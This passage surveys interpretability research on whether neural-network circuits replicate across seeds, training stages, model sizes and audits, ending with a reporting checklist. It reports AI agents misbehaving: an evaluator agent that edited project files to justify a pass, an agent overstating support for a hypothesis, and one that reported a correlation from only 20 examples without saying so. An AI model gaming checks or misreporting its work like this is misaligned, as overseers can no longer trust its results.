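Researchers studying modular addition went the opposite way, from two algorithms to one. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder, as when 9 o'clock plus 5 hours gives 2 o'clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms that networks use for this, both of which place the numbers around a circle. The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two points, while the pizza algorithm averages the points and gets the answer from the average's position inside the circle.

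McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of a more abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. In the networks, waves of different frequencies take the place of the divisors. A neuron is active for numbers near the peaks of its wave, and only the right answer is near a peak at every frequency. The frequencies a network uses differ from one training run to the next.

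An abstract description can be so vague that it fits any network. "The network finds the sum" is true of every network that does the task, and Sutter and colleagues proved that if any mapping between network and algorithm is allowed, any network matches any algorithm. McCracken and colleagues avoid this problem because their description has a testable implication, that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus (the number at which counting starts again). They confirmed this in transformers and in most of the simpler networks they trained. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding were the exception and used every available frequency.

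### From 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters

Language models do not allow such complete descriptions, but researchers can follow the parts of a known circuit from one model to another. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) did this in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's developers had saved 154 checkpoints of each model as it trained on 300 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues ran EAP-IG on these checkpoints for four tasks: IOI, Greater-Than, subject-verb agreement and choosing a pronoun to match a name. They kept the smallest circuit that reached 80% of the model's performance.

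Models of different sizes learned the tasks, and developed the kinds of attention heads the tasks require, after similar amounts of training. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and Name Mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion.

Individual heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the main successor head, a type that continues sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", but it lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 was acquiring it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly constant through such changes. A list of heads and their functions from one saved version of the model would therefore be wrong about some of them in a later version.

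To find out whether the algorithm changed too, Tigges and colleagues divided the IOI circuit into three steps and measured how much each step relied on the expected heads:

share = effect of ablating the expected heads / effect of ablating everything that could feed this step

If ablating all the components that feed the Name Movers lowers the logit difference by 2.0, and ablating only the S-Inhibition heads' input to them lowers it by 1.4, the S-Inhibition heads' share is 70%. The actual shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. Once the circuit had formed, none of the shares changed dramatically, even when individual heads did. The results were similar in models up to 2.8 billion parameters, although Pythia-160M did not use Duplicate Token heads and the larger models did.

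This is the best evidence that an algorithm can persist when the heads that carry it out change, but it is incomplete. With a share of 50%, a second mechanism could still account for much of the behavior. Tigges and colleagues also selected heads separately for each saved version, keeping only those that behaved as expected and whose removal hurt performance, which makes a high share more likely. They followed the algorithm over time only for IOI. They warn that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, might give different results, and that all their models come from one family with the same training data.

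A small model's circuit also lacks many of the components in a large model's circuit. The number of components rose with model size on all four tasks, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9. The set of components changed less during training in larger models. Méloux and colleagues' comparison of GPT-2 and Llama suggested the opposite, but it covered repeated circuit searches in finished models, not changes during training.

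### After fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on narrower data, such as instructions or mathematics. It is a milder change than a new seed because the fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights. Attention heads therefore still correspond by number, so researchers can test the same list of heads in both models.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) studied how fine-tuning changes the circuit for entity tracking, the ability to remember facts such as which object is in which box. Models fine-tuned on mathematics are much better at this. Largely the same circuit did the task before and after fine-tuning, by tracking the position of the right entity. The original model's circuit, run with the fine-tuned weights, did better than the entire original model. The improvement came mainly from better handling of the position information.

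So fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism without replacing it. This is encouraging for anyone who studies a base model and uses a fine-tuned one, but the result covers only one task. The fine-tuning was also modest compared with the long reinforcement learning that many recent models go through, and that training might change their mechanisms more.

### A 70-billion-parameter model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) tested whether circuit analysis methods work on a much larger model, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. It studied how the model answers multiple-choice questions, and in particular how it outputs the right answer's letter once it has identified that answer. Activation patching and the other standard tools worked without major changes and identified a small set of heads and MLP blocks that determine the output.

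Explaining the "correct letter" heads was harder. The researchers could reduce the heads' queries, keys and values to a few directions without losing performance on ordinary questions. Some of these directions seemed to represent an item's place in the list, such as "third option". This explanation was only partly right when the researchers replaced the usual A, B, C and D with random labels, which should have made no difference if the heads used only an item's place in the list.

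Friedman and colleagues found the same partial failure in much smaller transformers, where a few directions were enough on familiar data but not on new data. The failure is therefore not obviously caused by the model's size. The Chinchilla study did not look for the same heads in a smaller model, so it shows that the tools work at large scale but not that the findings hold across model sizes.

### Comparing two models without interpreting them

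All these comparisons require someone to describe the mechanism first, and the group networks show how easily descriptions can go wrong. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test for whether two models, A and B, work the same way that doesn't need a description:

1. Make a variant of A by altering components outside its circuit. The variant should still use A's mechanism.
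2. Measure how well a linear formula can convert A's activations into the variant's, and into B's.
3. Record whether the variant or B is closer to A.
4. Do the same for B, with a variant of B, and repeat the whole procedure n times.

If A and B share a mechanism, each variant should be closer than the other model only about half the time. If they don't, the variant should nearly always be closer. With s as the number of times that a variant was closer, out of 2n comparisons, the score is

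congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. Congruity is 1 if the variants are closer in 10 of them and 0.2 if they are closer in 18.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on models with known mechanisms. They wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its entries. They produced 100 transformers for each algorithm. Transformers with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups, so the score also reflects how different two algorithms are.

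On IOI, the average congruity between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found different versions of the circuit in GPT-2 and Pythia. If the method is right, interpreting Pythia-160M on this task would be enough to interpret Pythia-2.8B.

That would save a lot of work, but the test can't yet be relied on that much. Models in a family share training data and design as well as mechanisms, so their activations could be similar for any of these reasons. The test also requires knowing which components are outside the circuit, and for IOI Sun and Toneva took this from earlier studies. Researchers would therefore still have to find a circuit, though they wouldn't have to interpret it.

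The formula has another weakness because it adds the two directions together. If altering A changes its activations a lot and altering B changes its activations very little, A's variants could always be further from A than B is, while B's variants are always closer to B than A is. The total is then s = n, which gives a perfect congruity of 1 for two models that may have nothing in common. Two pairs, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, did get unexpectedly high scores. Sun and Toneva suggest that their Name Movers may be similar, but reporting the two directions separately would help to rule out this flaw as the cause.

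### Few families, mostly small models

Most direct comparisons of circuits between language models involve GPT-2 (2019) and Pythia (2023). More recent circuit studies have added Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, usually with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Only a few of these models, such as Gemma 3 and Qwen3, date from 2025. In these studies, researchers have mostly run a separate search in each model and compared the scores, which doesn't show whether the models share a mechanism.

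Researchers need models that differ in only one respect to separate the effects of seed, size and training stage, and Pythia is one of the few public collections that provide them. Trott notes that most developers don't release models trained with other seeds or versions from earlier in training, and that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones. A finding that holds across all Pythia models might therefore depend on something they share, such as their training data.

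### How much of a finding carries over

The more precisely a finding describes a circuit, the less of it carries over to other models. A list of head numbers is useless in a model trained from another seed, and it can become wrong within a single training run. The kinds of head and the order of the steps have stayed much more consistent, at least for simple tasks within the Pythia family. The group and modular addition networks used the same general method, but with different matrices or frequencies.

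The same type of attention head can hurt performance on a task in one model family and help in another. The Negative Name Movers make GPT-2 small slightly worse at IOI. Pythia has heads of the same type, called copy suppression heads because they lower the scores of words that the model is about to predict and that already appear in the prompt. But Tigges and colleagues found that these heads help Pythia with IOI. Before they act, the model already favours both names, and the heads mainly suppress the one that occurs more often, which is the wrong answer.

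A circuit found in one model is therefore best used as a hypothesis about another. It suggests which kinds of head to look for, roughly how deep they might be, and which heads should depend on which others. Researchers can test these predictions in the new model with ablation and patching, which takes much less work than finding the circuit from scratch. An edit or safety monitor that targets particular heads needs the same tests each time the developer retrains the model. In Pythia-160M, an edit or monitor aimed at the Name Mover in head 4.6 would have stopped working a tenth of the way through training.

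## Independent repeats, audits and benchmarks

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers testing their own methods or claims. A finding is more credible if other people can reproduce it. Rerunning the original code on the original data shows whether the published procedure produces the published numbers. Writing new code from the published description shows whether the result depends on a bug or an unrecorded setting. Changing the prompts, the model or other conditions shows whether the conclusion holds beyond the original experiment.

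A finding can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, rerunning the original code would probably have reproduced the IOI circuit's published faithfulness of 87% without showing that this figure depends on the ablation used, which Miller and colleagues found with their own software. Two teams can also disagree about what the same system does, as Chughtai's and Stander's teams did about networks trained on group multiplication.

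### Running the code as well as reading the paper

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, evaluated 30 pieces of interpretability research by running their code. Ten were published projects by human researchers with public code, and AI agents produced the other 20. For ten of those 20, the agent received the goal and hypothesis of an earlier study, such as the one on IOI, and had to plan and run the experiments itself. For the other ten, it received an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm.

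The evaluator, MechEvalAgent, was also an AI system, built on Anthropic's Claude Code. It read the plan, the code and the written report, ran the code, and answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions. To test whether the results could be repeated, a fresh session redid the experiments from the plan and code without seeing the report. A separate agent then compared the two sets of results, allowing a difference of 5%. Bai and colleagues ran every evaluation three times and counted a check as passed only if it passed all three times.

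In 7 of the 30 projects, the code did not carry out everything in the plan. Bai and colleagues took the plan for each human project from its paper. One of these papers, on removing concepts from language models, reported experiments on probing and on resistance to attack, but its public code included neither.

Outright contradictions between results and conclusions were rarer. Bai and colleagues' averages imply that only one project failed this check, apparently an agent's study of IOI. The agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. The agent may have remembered the published conclusion from its training data. Another agent studied how a model completes acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66, but the repeat gave 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples and had not said so.

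Bai and colleagues also report that over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, but the findings were more repeatable than this figure suggests. A project could fail because it contained repeated code, or because one block of code produced an error that the next block fixed. Human judges agreed with MechEvalAgent on the check for repeated code only 30% to 40% of the time. Similarly, 80% of projects failed on coherence, often because they reported no error bars or significance tests, which were missing from all 20 agent projects and four of the ten human ones.

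The evidence that running code helps is stronger. Three of the paper's authors graded the projects with the same checklist, one person per project, and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. Its agreement with the human judges was above 80%, but fell to about 45% when it could not run the code. But it needed supervision, because in early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass.

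None of this measures how often published circuits replicate. In the ten replication tasks, Bai and colleagues judged the quality of the agents' work, not whether the original findings were correct. Their generalisation checks were also lenient, because one successful example in a new model was enough to pass.

### Formal tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested published circuits directly. They are a different team from the Shi and colleagues who surveyed superposition. They turned three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests:

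- **Equivalence.** Score the circuit and the full model on each prompt. If they perform equally well, each should win about half the time. The circuit fails if its share of wins is clearly outside the range from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence.** Ablate the circuit and keep the rest of the model. If the circuit contained everything relevant, the scores of the remainder should be unrelated to the full model's scores on the same prompts.
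- **Minimality.** Remove one edge from the circuit and measure how much the score changes. Then add random paths to the circuit and do the same for their edges. Each original edge should matter more than 90% of the added ones.

They applied the tests to two circuits built into models with Tracr and four that researchers had found by hand:

| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
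|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Tracr models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring completion | Small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

None of the four hand-found circuits passed the equivalence test, one passed the independence test, and two passed the minimality test. The two circuits from an actual language model failed all three.

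The equivalence test counts how often a circuit outscores the model, not by how much. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails, while one with huge errors in both directions can pass, so failing doesn't show that a circuit approximates the model poorly. Passing either of the first two tests is also weak evidence, because a circuit passes unless the data show a clear failure. Shi and colleagues did not study how often circuits pass when they should fail.

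The minimality result is more informative. About half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit, and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit, could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues had reported that every head in their IOI circuit was necessary, but they counted a head as necessary if removing it mattered after certain other heads had been removed. Shi and colleagues removed single edges from the complete circuit, so their test may classify a connection that serves only as a backup as unnecessary.

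The circuits were still far better than chance. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. Ablating any of the four circuits also did more damage than ablating the same number of random edges outside that circuit.

But such damage can be misleading. When Shi and colleagues inserted values from corrupted prompts, ablating only the circuit for IOI or Greater-Than hurt performance more than ablating the entire model. This did not happen when they inserted zeros. One possible reason is that ablating everything gives consistent signals from a single prompt, while ablating only the circuit mixes signals from two.

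### An audit of causal assumptions

In *Position*, Lin and Liu examined whether papers explain why their experiments support a causal claim. Such a claim depends on what they call identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for the conclusion to follow from the measurement. For example, patching a head may change the model's answer. To conclude from this that the model normally uses the head, researchers must assume that patching did not activate a route that is usually idle. A large effect cannot confirm that assumption, because the effect could have come through that route.

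Lin and Liu hand-picked ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders and related methods, and one person classified them. None had a section listing its identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions, and four stated none explicitly. Five treated a measurement such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true, and three did so partially. The other two clearly separated measurement from assumption, but both were about how such measurements fail.

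Lin and Liu acknowledge that ten hand-picked papers can't give a rate for the field. Some of their classifications are also debatable. For example, they record no test of assumptions in the IOI paper by Wang and colleagues, who looked for evidence that their circuit was incomplete and reported finding some. Wang and colleagues also discovered the Backup Name Movers, a clear example of a route that becomes active after an intervention. However, their paper has no section explaining what these results mean for its main claim.

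A larger audit of 30 papers adds little. Two people classified the papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. They again found no section on identification assumptions, but an abstract would not contain one. They also disagreed so often that the number of papers judged to use a measurement in place of a causal argument was either 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

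### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues gives researchers a common test for new methods. Its four tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The main models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Each prompt comes with fixed corrupted versions, so two teams can't get different scores by choosing different corruptions. Researchers develop methods on public data, then submit results for scoring on a hidden test set.

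In the first track, researchers submit either circuits of several sizes or scores from which the organisers can build them. The organisers evaluate the circuits with the two area metrics described earlier. CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1.

The same method can get very different results on CPR and CMD. For IOI in Gemma-2 2B, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. These scores can't come from the same circuits, because if faithfulness averages 3.20 across all circuit sizes, its average distance from 1 must be at least 2.20. A method evidently has to select different edges for each metric, presumably the most helpful ones for CPR and the most influential ones, helpful or harmful, for CMD.

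Both measures also give little weight to small circuits, although researchers usually want to explain circuits with a few percent of the model's edges or fewer. They treat size as a proportion of the model's edges, so circuits with up to 10% of the edges account for only a tenth of the total area. A method can therefore fail completely at the sizes researchers care about and still score well. If its circuits had a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 5% and 1 from 10% onwards, its CMD would be about 0.07. The best score is 0, randomly chosen circuits score between 0.68 and 0.75, and a method whose circuits fail even with half the edges scores 0.75.

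Another test uses a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known IOI circuit. The best version of EAP-IG identified the true edges with an AUROC of 0.81. Exact patching had an AUROC of 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random scores.

### Later results and the second track

Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track of a 2025 competition based on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports no clear winner. One team averaged the scores from four methods and raised the CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples, then optimised which of the remaining edges to keep. Its CMD was excellent on most tasks but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama, where EAP-IG scored about 0.14. That task has only 110 prompts for finding a circuit. The third team scored complete paths through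 the model. Its CMD for IOI was good in GPT-2 small (0.02) but poor in Qwen (0.57).

The second track tests claims about where a model stores a particular variable, such as whether to carry a one when adding two numbers. A researcher proposes a location for the variable, and the test runs the model on 17 + 25 while giving that location the value it has when the model runs on 30 + 47. The first sum needs a carry and the second doesn't, so if the location holds the carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the proportion of such tests in which the model gives the predicted answer.

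Mueller and colleagues found little sign of a carry variable. The best method averaged only 54% across layers in Llama, and the results for Gemma were no better than chance. Other variables were easier to find, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice list. SAE features, which are meant to undo superposition, were generally no better than the plain dimensions of the model's activations. The most successful method learned directions specifically for each proposed variable.

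In the competition, one team improved on that method by adding nonlinear functions. The average score in Llama rose from 58% to 70% for the country a city belongs to. But Sutter and colleagues showed that flexible mappings can find variables that the model doesn't use, so the competition's organisers ask for further checks.

### What the benchmark leaves untested

MIB standardizes many of the choices that made earlier scores impossible to compare, including the corrupted prompts, the scoring formula and the circuit sizes. It does not test most of the changes that cause circuits to fail. The hidden IOI set has new names and objects, but Mueller and colleagues describe no held-out wordings for any task. A method could rank first even if its circuits fail on a new sentence pattern. Many circuits failed this way in Rai and colleagues' 136 comparisons.

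The circuit scores also don't show whether a second search would return the same edges, whether an entirely different circuit would score as well, or whether removing the circuit would damage other tasks. All the faithfulness tests ablate by inserting values from corrupted prompts. Méloux and colleagues' bootstrap experiments and Geng and colleagues' work on misranking suggest that a ranking of methods could depend on the sample and the ablation.

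*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, software that makes some of these extra checks easier. It offers 13 discovery methods, six kinds of evaluation and seven ways to apply a circuit, such as pruning the model. Six of the discovery methods have been tested on several model families, but the other seven have been tested only on IOI in GPT-2. Every search records the task, model, method, settings and scores in the same format. A second team can load this record and change one choice at a time, and can also build tasks from its own data. However, two teams that use the same software will share its bugs, so their agreement is less independent than it looks.

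### Why the counts do not add up to a replication rate

None of these studies measures how often circuit findings replicate across the field, and their counts can't be combined to estimate it because their units and standards differ. Bai and colleagues counted projects, Shi and colleagues counted circuits, Lin and Liu counted papers, and Rai and colleagues counted pairs of prompt variants. Depending on the study, a failure could be a missing section, a failed statistical test or a line of broken code.

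The samples also overlap. The IOI result appears in Shi and colleagues' tests, Lin and Liu's audit, MIB, and Bai and colleagues' replication tasks, so a pooled figure would count it several times. The samples aren't random either. Researchers test famous circuits the most, and these may be more or less reliable than the average circuit.

Measuring a real replication rate would require a random sample of published circuit claims. For each claim, someone would have to decide in advance what counts as success, and a team without a stake in the result would have to write new code. The study would also have to report separate rates for reruns, new code and changed conditions, because a finding such as the IOI circuit could replicate in a rerun but fail under changed conditions.

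### Reporting rules and a combined checklist

Several groups have proposed rules that would make such repeats easier. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report how much a circuit varies across bootstrap samples, justify their settings and test the circuit with noise. Sheng and Fu want papers to specify details including the extraction rule, the size threshold, the handling of ties, the random baseline, and whether two circuits share heads or connections. Lin and Liu ask authors to say whether their claim is causal, number the assumptions behind it, explain what would count against each one, and say how the conclusions would change if one failed. Bai and colleagues want every paper to include its plan, code and data.

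The proposals address different errors. Bootstrap samples can reveal an edge that was included in the circuit by chance, but not a bias that affects every sample. A clear comparison rule prevents misleading overlap scores, but it can't show that either circuit is the mechanism. A list of assumptions makes the argument easier to criticise, although authors could fill it with standard phrases. None of the proposals explicitly includes a test on wordings left out of the search, even though some of the largest failures have appeared on such wordings.

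The following checklist combines these rules with the failures that researchers have documented:

| What to do | A failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| Release the code, data and exact prompts behind every number | An agent reported a correlation from only 20 examples without saying so |
| Specify the ablation, the parts ablated and the faithfulness formula | The IOI circuit scores 87% or well over 100%, depending on these choices |
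| Repeat the search on new samples and report how much the circuit varies | In Pythia-1.4B, three searches agreed on only about a quarter of the edges for copying words |
| Give a random baseline for any overlap, and say how ties were broken | An overlap of 0.67 between two models fell to 0.03 with random tie-breaking |
| Report a high percentile of the circuit's error beside the average | On one IOI prompt, the circuit's top prediction was "them" and the model's was "Tiffany" |
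| Test the circuit on wordings that the search did not use | Only 43 of 136 pairs of task variants transferred in both directions |
| Search for a second faithful circuit with different edges | Two accurate IOI circuits in GPT-2 had an overlap of 0.04 |
| State the assumptions behind the mechanism and test a prediction that could fail | With both names repeated, the IOI circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain |
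| Remove the circuit and measure its effect on other tasks | Removing another task's component circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own |
| Repeat the analysis in another model or training run | A Name Mover head in Pythia-160M lost its function during training |

The first five items apply to any circuit paper, and most take little work once the code exists. Whether the other five are needed depends on the claim. Researchers who describe a circuit only as sufficient for 1,000 prompts from one template don't need to test other models, but if they call it the model's method for a task, they should at least try new wordings and look for a rival circuit. Claims about language models in general require the last item.
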